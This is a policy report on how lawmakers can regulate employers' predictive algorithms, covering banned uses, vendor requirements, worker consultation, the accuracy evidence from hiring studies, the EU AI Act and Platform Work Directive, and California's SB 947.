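# Regulating predictive algorithms at work: banned uses, vendor requirements and shared control over deployment

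## What do predictive algorithms do at work, and what are the options for regulating them?

A predictive algorithm uses data about past cases to estimate something unknown about a person. Employers use these algorithms on job applicants and staff to estimate who will perform well, quit or have an accident and, more contentiously, who would support a union or accept lower pay. Managers usually receive the estimate as a score, ranking or recommendation. Software like this, which assists or replaces a human decision about a person, is called an automated decision system. Algorithmic management is the broader practice of using software to carry out or support managers' tasks, from hiring and scheduling to evaluation and dismissal.

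Lawmakers can govern these predictions in three main ways. They can ban particular uses, regardless of the software's quality. They can set minimum requirements for the vendor, meaning the company that builds or sells the system (the "provider" in EU law, the "developer" in Colorado's). Or they can give workers and their representatives a share in deciding whether, why and how an employer uses a system, which this report calls cooperative deployment. A fourth position is that existing discrimination, privacy and labour law is enough.

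### From old records to a decision

A hypothetical retailer with 4,000 shop staff loses too many of them every year and decides to buy a score that estimates each worker's risk of quitting. The vendor starts with five years of personnel files from several retail chains, which record start dates, shifts, absences, pay, and whether the person left. It then has to choose a target, the outcome that the score will estimate. "Will quit" is too vague to compute, so the vendor settles on "resigned within six months". Under that definition, a cashier whose manager pushed her out counts the same as one who found a better job.

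The vendor's software then fits a model to the old files. The model is a formula, often a very long one, chosen to give high scores to people who left and low scores to people who stayed. The formula is then used to calculate a score from a current employee's record. A score of 0.34, for example, means that roughly a third of past workers with similar records resigned within six months.

The scores affect no one until the retailer picks a threshold, say 0.30, and an action for everyone above it. Suppose that 500 of the 4,000 workers score above the threshold, with an average score of 0.40. If the scores are right on average, which is a big assumption, about 200 of the 500 would resign and 300 would stay. A lower threshold would catch more of the workers who will leave, but also more who had no plans to.

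How an employer uses the scores matters at least as much as how they are calculated. With the same model and the same scores, the retailer could offer all 500 a better rota, or it could drop them from its training scheme because it thinks training people who are likely to leave wastes money. If it drops them, 300 people lose training because of what strangers with similar records once did.

### What employers use them for

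*SB 947* (2026) divides automated decision systems at work into those that rank workers, those that predict something about them and those that give them directions. The paper is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a state bill on these systems, and its product examples come from the UC Berkeley Labor Center. In hiring, Harver scores applicants on behavioural and personality assessments, ranks them by predicted fit and lets the employer set the cut-off. For turnover, Perceptyx analyses staff surveys and personnel data to predict "retention risk". Its Union Vulnerability Index predicts union support by flagging groups or locations where organising looks likely, so that the employer can plan a response. It is legally significant that the index rates groups and sites rather than named people.

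Performance tools are a less clear case of prediction. Centrical ranks workers on task completion, accuracy and sales, and WorkTime gives office staff productivity and distraction scores based on their computer activity. Both products describe what a worker has already done. But a manager who uses these rankings or scores to decide whom to promote or let go is treating them as predictions, because the manager is assuming that past performance will continue.

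Such scores can also affect pay. In British call centres, software rates recorded calls for sentiment, and union representatives report that the ratings can change a worker's variable pay by up to 40 per cent (Pannini and Benassi, 2026, *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*). According to a 2022 White House document cited by the California committee, a company put AI-powered cameras in its delivery vans to evaluate drivers' road safety habits, but the system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and drivers lost a bonus as a result.

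Scheduling and task-allocation algorithms are used more to direct workers than to predict outcomes. Amadeus HotSOS sends hotel housekeepers real-time instructions and reorders their tasks as guests check in. *Regulating AI at Work*, a June 2026 policy blueprint by the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl, gives the example of BT Group, the British telecoms company, which built its own algorithm to match repair jobs to field engineers.

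### How common the tools are

The newest European figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer, a poll for the EU institutions, which the European Commission published on 14 October 2026. It surveyed small and medium-sized enterprises and "mid-caps", the companies just above them in size, but not the largest employers. EUbusiness reported in *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) that 42% of these firms already used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to. About 90% said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. 49% of the firms did not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff.

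The 42% covers uses as different as customer chatbots and scores for the risk that an employee will quit. Customer service was the most common use, at 47%, ahead of monitoring performance and productivity (36%) and logistics, planning and staff scheduling (30%). EUbusiness gives the 36% as a share of all the companies interviewed, but The Brussels Times, in *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), gives all three figures as shares of the firms that already use the tools. If The Brussels Times is right, about 15% of the firms in the sample use the tools to monitor performance, and about 13% use them to plan or schedule. The published figures don't show how many firms predict anything about an individual.

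Two other surveys measure different things from the Eurobarometer. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about a fifth of EU businesses used AI of any kind in 2025. The Eurobarometer came later and also counted management software that contains no AI. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) put the share of workers using AI at 30%, but that figure counts people who work with AI, not people whose employers use it to score them.

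The evidence for the United States is thinner. *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), a report for the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, acknowledges that prevalence is difficult to measure. It cites a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of the workforce experienced digital monitoring and one-third worked under automated management of tasks and schedules. Supporters of the California bill cite a 2025 poll by the company ResumeBuilder, in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions such as raises and layoffs, and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. That result is hard to reconcile with the Eurobarometer's 2%, although the American poll counted managers who use AI this way, while the European one counted decisions.

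### Who knows what

A score passes from the vendor to the deployer (the organisation that uses it on people, here the employer) and ends with the worker, and at each step one party lacks information that another has. The retailer's vendor knows which files the model was built from, what the target was and how any tests turned out, but knows little about what each customer does with the scores. The retailer knows its own threshold and its plans for the 500, but probably could not explain why a given cashier scored 0.34. Adams-Prassl points out that managers often do not understand the capabilities and failures of the technology they buy.

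The cashier knows why she was absent in March but may not know that the score exists. Call-centre workers, who could not see the criteria for their scores, told Pannini and Benassi of unexplained drops. The van drivers each knew that another car had cut in, but the company saw only the penalty. Criminal-record checks create the same problem in hiring. Employers hire outside companies to search large databases, and Adams-Prassl writes that the resulting reports frequently contain errors, such as a match with the wrong person, and get little or no manual review before the employer receives them. The applicant could spot that mistake immediately, but she is the last to see the report, if she sees it at all.

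BT's chain was short because BT built the tool itself, but chains are often longer. Tung and colleagues describe hundreds of smaller vendors that supply staffing agencies, temp firms and sector-specific platforms, so a worker may not even know which company scored her. When an employer buys software, responsibility spreads along the supply chain and each party can blame another. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that the law should prevent this by keeping employers responsible for software that vendors supply and making vendors answer for flawed systems as well.

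### Where each option takes hold

A ban on certain uses targets the retailer's purpose, so it would apply however good the score was. A legislature might forbid employers to predict resignations at all, or forbid only certain ways of acting on the prediction. Such bans are difficult to draft. The California bill, as it stood in June 2026, would stop employers from predicting a worker's behaviour, beliefs or intentions in order to make an employment-related decision. Its definition of such decisions includes access to training and work schedules, so the retailer could not use the score to cut people from the training scheme, but it could not use the score to improve the rota either.

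Minimum vendor requirements apply to the product before the retailer signs a contract. The vendor might have to test the score, document the records and target used to build it, and meet an accuracy standard. It might also need a bias audit, which tests whether results differ between groups such as sexes or races. One common measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the retailer pays a retention bonus to everyone above the threshold, and 14% of the men and 11% of the women receive it, the impact ratio for women is 11/14, or about 0.79.

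Such requirements cannot easily control what the retailer chooses to do with a score. It can use a well-tested, fully documented score to exclude people from training just as well as to improve their rotas. Aude Cefaliello, Phoebe Moore and Robert Donoghue make a version of this objection in a 2023 article on health and safety that Adams-Prassl recommends. They argue that rules in the "safety by design" tradition concentrate on the design phase and deal poorly with risks that arise in use.

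Cooperative deployment gives workers a say in the decision to introduce the system. They could exercise it through a union or a works council (a body that a firm's employees elect and that has legal rights to information, consultation or consent). Either might accept the score for rotas but refuse it for training, ask why the threshold is 0.30, or reject the system altogether. This is also the only option that takes account of what the cashier knows about her absences before the score does any harm. In a single but encouraging case, workers at BT helped to design the scheduling system. By Adams-Prassl's account, the company got the savings it had hoped for and engineers kept some say over their schedules.

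But consultation can come too late. Employers in the call-centre study often consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt the tools. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence; by then the retailer has signed the contract.

### Is existing law enough?

The case for keeping existing law unchanged is strongest for discrimination law. It bars employers from treating people worse because of characteristics such as sex, race, age or disability, and in Europe it also covers indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. It applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, a barrister who formerly worked on the Oxford project, argued in 2023 that European equality law is "remarkably robust" against biased algorithms, that most of its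 gaps are older than the algorithms, and that legislators should reinforce it rather than reform it. Adams-Prassl agrees that it can apply to biased systems, but notes that it operates after the harm has occurred and that claimants struggle to get evidence. It would also do little to help the 300 retail workers if the score is equally inaccurate for men and women.

Privacy law governs the data these systems use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to learn what an organisation holds about them and to correct it, and restricts certain fully automated decisions. California's privacy agency is tasked with writing rules on access to automated decision-making and on opting out of it. But Aloisi and De Stefano observe that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. Adams-Prassl counts anonymous data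 and inferences among the law's gaps. The union index may fall into this gap, because a rating of a whole shop may involve no personal data by the time a manager reads it.

Labour law covers pay, working time, safety, dismissal and the right to organise, and EU law also entitles workers' representatives to information and consultation on substantial changes to the organisation of work. The EU's most specific rules on algorithmic management are in the Platform Work Directive. They include information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a right to contest those decisions, and member states had until the start of December 2026 to write the rules into national law, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The rules protect people who work through apps for services such as delivery and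 rides, but not the retailer's cashiers. The Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act would include a chapter on algorithmic management in conventional employment, but the Commission had not adopted it by the end of November.

So even if Kelly-Lyth's argument is entirely right, it supports the fourth position for only one of the three bodies of law. American critics of new rules tend to make a different argument. A coalition of trade associations told California legislators that the bill would burden even low-risk tools and discourage the use of software that might reduce bias. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a broader earlier bill in October 2025, accepted that unregulated use can harm workers in certain cases and asked for legislation aimed at specific misuse. That is closer to supporting narrow prohibitions than to leaving the law as it is. Tung and colleagues want both strict enforcement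 of existing laws and new ones.

### The Oxford blueprint

Adams-Prassl sets out eight options for new rules, the most complete recent list. Adams-Prassl did not write them to match the three headings above, and some fit badly.

| Option | What it would do | Closest heading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forbid monitoring in certain settings, such as private spaces, and for certain purposes, such as predicting whether workers will exercise legal rights | Prohibited use |
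| 2 | Allow algorithmic management only on a few legal grounds, and only where proportionate | Prohibited use, in effect |
| 3 | Make employers tell applicants and workers about the systems they use | None |
| 4 | Give worker representatives the same information, and the right to bring collective claims | Cooperative deployment |
| 5 | Forbid automated dismissal | Prohibited use |
| 6 | Give workers a right to accurate decisions, with reasons, human review and correction | None |
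| 7 | Make employers inform and consult representatives on buying, configuring and deploying systems | Cooperative deployment |
| 8 | Make employers assess the effects on working conditions every year | None, though representatives take part |

Option 2 would probably forbid most turnover scores, although it never mentions them. An employer could rely only on strict necessity for the employment contract, a legal obligation or someone's vital interests. Workers' consent and the employer's "legitimate interests" would no longer be enough. The retailer would have to argue that it cannot perform its contract with a cashier without estimating her chance of quitting, and it is hard to imagine that argument succeeding.

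Option 6 resembles an accuracy standard for vendors, but it binds the employer and applies to individual decisions after they are made. It also works better for correcting records than for challenging forecasts. The cashier can have the retailer's file corrected if it has the wrong number of absences. But if every entry is right and she never meant to leave, there may be no false fact to correct. She would then have to challenge the validity of the method, which is much harder for one worker to do.

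No option in the table sets minimum requirements for vendors. Adams-Prassl's own "requirements" category places duties on employers, and vendors are mentioned chiefly because an employer's notice to staff would have to name the supplier of any outside software. For duties on vendors, he points to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems, including those for employment, to design them for an appropriate level of accuracy and for effective human oversight.

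## How accurate are predictions about individual workers?

Predictions about workers go wrong in three ways that need different remedies. A score can be mistaken, as with the cashier who scored 0.34 but never meant to leave. It can be right on average but treat one group worse, for instance by wrongly flagging women who will stay more often than men who will stay. Or it can be right but used for a bad purpose, as when an employer uses an accurate forecast of union support to head off a union. Better testing can reduce error, and discrimination law and bias audits address unfairness between groups. None of these helps when the prediction is accurate and the employer's purpose is the problem, so someone has to forbid the use or have the power to refuse it. Kim (2022) makes similar distinctions in *AI and Inequality* and concludes that the law probably restrains discriminatory tools to some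 extent but does little about the power that prediction gives employers over their staff.

### Most flagged workers may be false alarms

A tool that predicts which workers will quit can be useful even if most of the workers it flags would stay. Suppose 50 of 1,000 workers will quit in the next six months, and a tool flags 80% of them and 20% of the other 950. It flags 40 workers who will quit and 190 who will stay, so only 17% of the 230 flagged workers will quit. That is still more than three times the average rate of 5%, and only 10 of the 770 unflagged workers will quit.

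This happens because stayers outnumber quitters by 19 to one, so even a moderate error rate among the stayers produces more flags than all the quitters together. If *b* is the share of workers who will quit (the base rate), *s* the share of quitters the tool catches and *f* the share of stayers it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged workers who would really quit is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). With *s* at 80% and *f* at 20%, the answer depends heavily on *b*:

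| Quitters per 1,000 workers | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged workers who would quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 150 | 120 | 170 | 41% |
| 300 | 240 | 140 | 63% |

The tool is the same in every row. A vendor could test it in call centres where 30% of staff leave, report the result honestly, and sell the tool to an office where 5% do. An overall accuracy figure doesn't help the buyer much either. In the top row, the tool is correct for 800 of the 1,000 workers, but a rule that flags nobody would be correct for 950.

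Researchers usually report another number, the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen worker who quit has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen worker who stayed, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50 and a perfect score gives 1.00. The tool in the table has an AUC of 0.80 if managers see only a flag or no flag. That is good by the standards of this field, but the tool can still be wrong about five out of six of the people it flags.

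### The case against predictive optimization

Some critics doubt that any accuracy standard can make these tools acceptable. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) coined the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, listed 47 possible examples and chose eight consequential ones as case studies. Only one, the hiring platform HireVue, concerns work, while the rest cover matters such as bail, child welfare and loans. Wang and colleagues argue that their seven objections all follow from the way developers build such systems and that better engineering therefore won't remove them.

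One objection is that employers want people who will do the job well, but a model has to be trained to predict something countable. HireVue's targets have included sales figures for sales staff, one-year retention for flight attendants and average client ratings for tutors. A salesperson can have the highest sales while being rude to customers and unhelpful to colleagues. Kim points out that nobody can give the correct definition of a good employee, unlike in spam filtering, where an email is either junk or it isn't.

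HireVue needs data on about 400 people in a job to build a custom model, and those people are the ones the company already chose to hire, who may differ a good deal from those who apply. Prediction is also limited because some of what makes people quit, such as a partner's job offer in another city, hasn't happened yet when the software calculates the score. HireVue's published AUCs run from 0.68 to 0.81, so the tool in the table above would be near the top of that range. Accuracy can also fall once customers start using a product. Wang and colleagues recount that the health software company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals used it before an outside study measured an AUC of 0.63.

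The objection about fairness is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a tool flags workers who are likely to quit in two groups of 1,000. In each group it catches 80% of the quitters, and 40% of those it flags would quit. If 100 people in the first group will quit, the tool flags 200 and wrongly includes 120 of the 900 stayers (13%). If 200 people in the second group will quit, it flags 400 and wrongly includes 240 of the 800 stayers (30%). A stayer in the second group is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, although the designers treated the groups alike. If they equalised the rates of false alarms, either the share of quitters caught or the chance that a flagged worker would quit would have to differ between the groups. Someone has to choose between these kinds of fairness, and that choice can't be derived from the data.

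Applicants also adapt to the tools. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that wearing glasses or having a fuller bookshelf in the background has raised scores in some video interviews. The journalist Hilke Schellmann scored consistently well on one hiring tool while reading aloud an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. Wang and colleagues argue that an employer that gives rejected people a real explanation and appeal spends much of the money the software was meant to save.

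The remaining objection, and the most important one for turnover scores, is that a good prediction does not tell the employer what to do. A cashier who is moving away and a cashier who hates her shifts may have the same score, but a better rota will keep only the second. The decision can also change the outcome. If the retailer drops high scorers from its training scheme and some leave as a result, the score will look more accurate than it was. Economists led by Jon Kleinberg have argued that many decisions need only a forecast, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires only a guess about rain. Wang and colleagues reply that none of the cases they examined is like that. Their reply is convincing for turnover scores but less so for hiring, where an employer with two applicants and one vacancy does mostly need to know which would do better. All four have since contributed to a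 paper on the same problem with a much larger group, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization systems are "presumptively illegitimate" and that developers and the organisations that use them should have to justify them by answering 27 questions. The abstract of the 2024 journal version drops that phrase and says instead that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

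The paper supports weaker conclusions than lawmakers have drawn from it. In its analysis of the state bill, the California committee mentions the 47 applications and the conclusion that such tools often fall well short of their promised benefits. It also quotes a book by two of the paper's authors, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which says predictive AI "often does not work at all". But Wang and colleagues assessed only eight systems, and they relied on documents and earlier research rather than tests of their own. By their own grading, most of the evidence on HireVue is partial or circumstantial. They blame secrecy, with some justification, since HireVue published an audit in 2020 on terms that forbade readers to share its findings.

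A bigger gap is that the seven objections are based on comparing the tools with their vendors' promises, not with what the employer would do otherwise. Wang and colleagues accept that alternatives matter and suggest some, including a partial lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard. They also accept that hiring needs less justification than bail, because a rejected applicant can usually try other employers with other criteria. Both concessions can be checked against evidence.

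### When managers overruled the test

For most employers, the realistic alternative to a score is a manager's judgement, and the score has the better record in routine jobs. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of the workers whose jobs had ended had stayed 99 days or less, much of it in paid training. The firms gradually introduced an online test whose vendor had chosen the questions that best predicted later performance. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could see the rating but were free to ignore it.

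Because different sites adopted the test at different times, the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it, across nearly 266,000 hires. Those hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. The researchers then looked at exceptions, where a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one over a yellow or green. Managers one standard deviation above the average in exceptions hired people who stayed for about 6% less time. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, those who made more of them should have hired better staff. Some passed-over applicants got jobs later, which allowed a more direct comparison. Greens and yellows initially passed over for a red stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the red.

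Managers may have accepted shorter stays to get faster workers. Hoffman and colleagues had hourly output for about a quarter of the hires and found no sign of this trade-off, though these estimates are noisy.

The study has limits. It did not randomly assign managers to follow or ignore the test, and its data don't show job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned him down looks the same as one who overruled the test. The work was solitary and repetitive, and the study notes that a manager's impressions may be worth more in complex jobs. The results are also more than a decade old. Still, they show how a tool can be weak at predicting how long an individual will stay but valuable to the firm, because small differences add up over thousands of hires. Among workers whose jobs had ended, greens had stayed only 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds.

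Older research on selection mostly agrees. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Nathan Kuncel and co-authors among studies finding that algorithms reduce the errors of human judgement in many fields. A 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter found that ability tests, personality tests and structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, predict performance substantially better than unstructured methods. But Paul Sackett and colleagues corrected for statistical distortions in 2022 and lowered the estimates for many methods, as Shafiq (2026) points out in *Decision Traces*. A vendor that still quotes the older figures is probably overstating what its test can do.

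### Accurate at one employer, useless at the next

The best recent evidence for prediction comes from Mexico. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) uses data from a hiring platform that serves large employers. Applicants use a WhatsApp chatbot to answer 42 questions on traits such as rule adherence and emotional control. For each employer, the platform builds a separate model to predict who will still be there after 90 days. The study covered a consumer goods company, a coffee chain and a clothing retailer. At each, the firm's own model ranked a worker who stayed above one who left at least 85% of the time (an AUC of 0.85 or more). These results are better than any HireVue reported, and the models used no work history.

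The same models did no better than chance when applied to the other two firms. Although the questions were identical, the relationship between workers' answers and whether they stayed differed between firms. At two of the firms, for example, higher emotional control scores in the middle of the range went with a higher predicted chance of staying, but at the third they went with a lower one.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that predictive AI does not work at all. It also clearly illustrates Wang and colleagues' objection that a model's training data rarely match the place where an employer uses it. The retailer's vendor built its quitting score from the files of several chains. The Mexican firms were in different lines of business, so pooling the records of similar shops may work better than applying a coffee chain's model to a warehouse. But the retailer can't know whether it does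 until someone checks the score on its own staff, and a certificate from the vendor's other customers would provide little evidence.

Shafiq's own study is less impressive, and it comes from a company that sells hiring scores. It covers 10,765 agents hired by a large American insurer. Of 3,597 skills listed in applicants' profiles, none reliably predicted that an agent would reach the company's sales threshold, and 30 predicted failure. A personality test had an AUC of 0.647, or 0.735 when combined with other data, but only 229 agents had both taken the test and worked there long enough to be counted. Of the agents with insurance experience, 28% reached the threshold, compared with 34% of those without. Experience may not be bad for sales, since the study included only people who were hired, and those hired without experience may have had other strengths that persuaded the recruiter. The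 finding still counts against filters that reject applicants whose CVs lack the right keywords.

Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026) compared job interviews by AI voice agents with interviews by human recruiters. According to Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, the researchers randomly assigned more than 70,000 applicants for healthcare, IT and industrial jobs to a recruiter, to the AI or to a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%, although professional recruiters had forecast otherwise, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Since job starts and 30-day employment rose by almost the same proportion, the new hires were probably about as likely to stay as before. Jabarian and Henkel found no fall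 in the new hires' productivity, and they credit the more consistent interviews, which gave recruiters more relevant information. The AI therefore improved the evidence recruiters used to judge applicants, but the experiment did not test whether the AI could have judged them itself.

### One vendor, many employers

Wang and colleagues were less critical of predictions in hiring because a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. That reason is weaker if the next employer uses the same vendor. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, tested this on real decisions. They obtained the records of pymetrics, a company whose applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. For each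 client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. Using these models, it recommended against 42% of applications on average. Bommasani and colleagues treat that as a rejection, because employers with thousands of applicants rarely look at those who aren't recommended.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Some of this would happen by chance. If applicants had an independent 42% chance of rejection at each position, about 3% of those who applied to four would be rejected from all four (0.42⁴). Bommasani and colleagues calculated this more precisely, using each position's own rejection rate, and found more total rejection than chance predicts at every number of applications. They ran the same comparison on an earlier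 experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms that did not share one screening system. In that experiment, total rejection was about as common as chance predicts.

One reason is that applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so the same results were used for each job they applied for in that time. In addition, 42 models served more than one employer, which made a second application to the same model pointless, though few applicants were in that position. To find out whether rejected people had applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people don't apply for every job, and when the simulation restricted them to jobs that similar applicants had tried, they needed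 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The same records show that an average can hide unfairness to a group. When all positions were combined, no racial group's impact ratio was below 0.8, the usual American threshold for scrutiny. But when each position was measured separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 in about 11% of positions, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

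Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. Some of the 4% may really have been unsuited to all ten jobs. The evidence also comes from one vendor and its games, and most people in the data applied only once. Employers that share a vendor don't always get the same results. The Mexican firms used one questionnaire, but their models gave different results. Training may explain the difference. Each Mexican firm's model was trained on which of its workers stayed, whereas pymetrics models were trained to recognise people who resembled existing staff, and staff at large companies may resemble one another. An employer can't detect this problem by testing its own tool, however carefully, because the problem shows up only when several employers' records are examined together.

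### What accuracy can settle

Testing a score's accuracy at the firm that will use it can show whether the vendor's claim is true. The Mexican platform used a workable method. Before a firm began using its scores, the firm hired as usual while the platform recorded who stayed. The retailer could test its quitting score in a similar way by calculating it for all 4,000 staff, keeping it from managers, and counting the resignations six months later. Hiring scores are harder to check once they are in use. As Kim notes, wrongful rejections stay invisible, because the employer never learns how the people it turned away would have done. Employers have the same problem when managers reject applicants without using a score.

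A test like that would show the retailer how many of its flagged workers were false alarms, but its managers, its workers or a legislature would still have to decide how many are too many. In the first example, there were 190 false alarms for every 40 real quitters. That ratio may be acceptable if flagged workers get a better rota but not if they lose their training, and a figure such as 0.80 doesn't reflect that difference.

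Inaccuracy is also a weak reason for a permanent ban. The California committee defends the bill's ban on predicting workers' behaviour partly by citing evidence that such predictions fail. For early resignations in routine jobs, that argument is already weaker than it was in 2023. A ban would also return many decisions to managers, whose exceptions led to worse results in Hoffman and colleagues' study. The bill separately forbids predicting whether workers will exercise their legal rights. The case for that rule doesn't depend on predictions being inaccurate, because a union index that was always right would be more dangerous to workers than one that was usually wrong.

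## Which predictions about workers are already banned?

For most of 2026, California's bill SB 947 would have banned employers from predicting what their workers will do. Legislators removed that ban in August, and the law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September forbids much less. Employers must comply with it from 1 July 2027. The EU already bans a few kinds of prediction, mostly about emotions and union activity, but its longest list of bans protects only people who work through apps. None of these laws stops a retailer from estimating which cashiers will quit.

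### Inputs, inferences and purposes

A ban can apply to an input, an inference or a purpose. An input ban keeps certain data, such as private messages, out of the software. An inference ban forbids an employer from inferring a particular thing about a worker, such as their mood or how likely they are to quit, whatever data it uses. A purpose ban allows the calculation but forbids the employer from using the result for certain purposes.

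If the retailer's score for predicting resignations drew on messages between cashiers, an input ban would require the vendor to delete the messages and rebuild the score. An inference ban on predicting resignations would prohibit the score altogether. A purpose ban might stop the retailer from using the score to choose who gets training, but still let it use the score to improve rotas.

Input bans are the easiest to check, because an inspector can read the list of data that the software uses, but they are also easy to get round. Software that can't use the cashiers' messages may infer nearly as much from who swaps shifts with whom. An inference ban forbids the prediction whatever data it is based on, but a vendor can relabel a forbidden output, for instance by selling a score that predicts quitting as a measure of "engagement". Under a purpose ban, someone has to prove what the employer meant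 to do with the score, and the employer usually holds the evidence.

Adams-Prassl gives several examples of bans on input data. New South Wales prohibits employers from watching staff in changing rooms and bathrooms, and some EU countries do not let them process workers' data from private spaces. EU data protection law also restricts the use of data that reveals union membership. Bans on prediction itself are newer, and most are defined by both what is inferred and the purpose of inferring it.

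### Emotions and union membership in the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans several practices, including the use of AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, both to vendors that sell such systems and to employers that use them.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on Article 5 don't bind the courts, but they settle many borderline cases in practice. In the Commission's reading, the ban applies only when software infers emotions from biometric data, which means measurements of the body or physical behaviour, such as those taken from a person's face, voice or typing. The ban therefore covers software that concludes from a cashier's smile that she is happy, but not software that only notes the smile. The ban also protects job applicants.

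The Commission reads the two exceptions narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to catch thieves or prevent fraud. General monitoring of stress at work and tools for spotting burnout or depression among staff don't qualify under either exception. But under the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, pain and fatigue are physical states, not emotions, so a system that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep doesn't need an exception.

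The EU ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, which doesn't include written words. A call centre therefore may not use software that judges an agent's mood from her tone of voice, but it may use software that reaches the same conclusion from a transcript of the call, even though either rating could cost her the same bonus. The guidelines also allow a call centre to detect anger in its customers' voices. An employer could then rate agents by how angry their callers sound, and it isn't obvious that the ban would prevent this.

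Article 5 also forbids biometric systems that classify people individually to infer certain sensitive facts, including race, political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation and trade union membership. The rule on union membership is very narrow. It would cover software that claimed to recognise union members by face or voice, which is hard to imagine working, but not software that makes the same guess from staff surveys or emails. Adams-Prassl adds that some management software may not meet the Act's definition of AI, in which case Article 5 does not apply.

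### A longer list for platform workers

Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive goes much further but covers far fewer people. It applies to digital labour platforms, the companies behind the apps, when they use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them.

Article 7 bars a platform from processing data about a worker's private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives, and from collecting data while she is neither working nor offering to work. The platform also may not infer her health, disability, migration status, political opinions or union membership, among other things, or process data on her emotional or psychological state. The ban on emotional data applies whether or not the data is biometric and has no exception for medical or safety reasons, so the transcript software that the AI Act permits in a call centre would be illegal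 if a delivery platform used it to rate couriers' moods.

Article 7 also forbids platforms from processing personal data to predict the exercise of fundamental rights. It lists freedom of association, collective bargaining and action, and the right to information and consultation, but introduces them with the word "including", so other rights may also be covered. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also contains a right to parental leave and a right to go to court, so forecasting which couriers will take parental leave or sue is probably illegal as well. Making a banned forecast is a violation even without proof that the platform acted on it.

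These rules protect self-employed couriers as well as employees, and they apply from the start of recruitment. But a directive binds private companies only through national law, so couriers in a country that missed the December deadline may have to wait for protection. The rules also cover only personal data, so they may not apply to a forecast about a whole district that identifies nobody. Adams-Prassl would extend the ban on predicting the exercise of legal rights to all workers and to anonymous data.

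### Why Newsom vetoed SB 7

California's first attempt was SB 7, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney that the legislature passed in 2025. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October that year. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he complained mainly that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools. He also objected to its ban on employers using customer ratings as the main data for an automated decision system, because he thought such ratings were a valuable way to reward good employees.

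Newsom's remaining reason, according to the Senate Labor Committee's analysis of SB 947, was that he wanted to see how well the California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions worked before signing a new law on discipline and dismissal. The agency had finalised those rules only in September, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They will require businesses to give notice before using automated technology for significant decisions, and to let people opt out unless, for example, they can appeal to a human reviewer. Newsom signed SB 947 three months before that date, so he did not wait to see how the rules worked.

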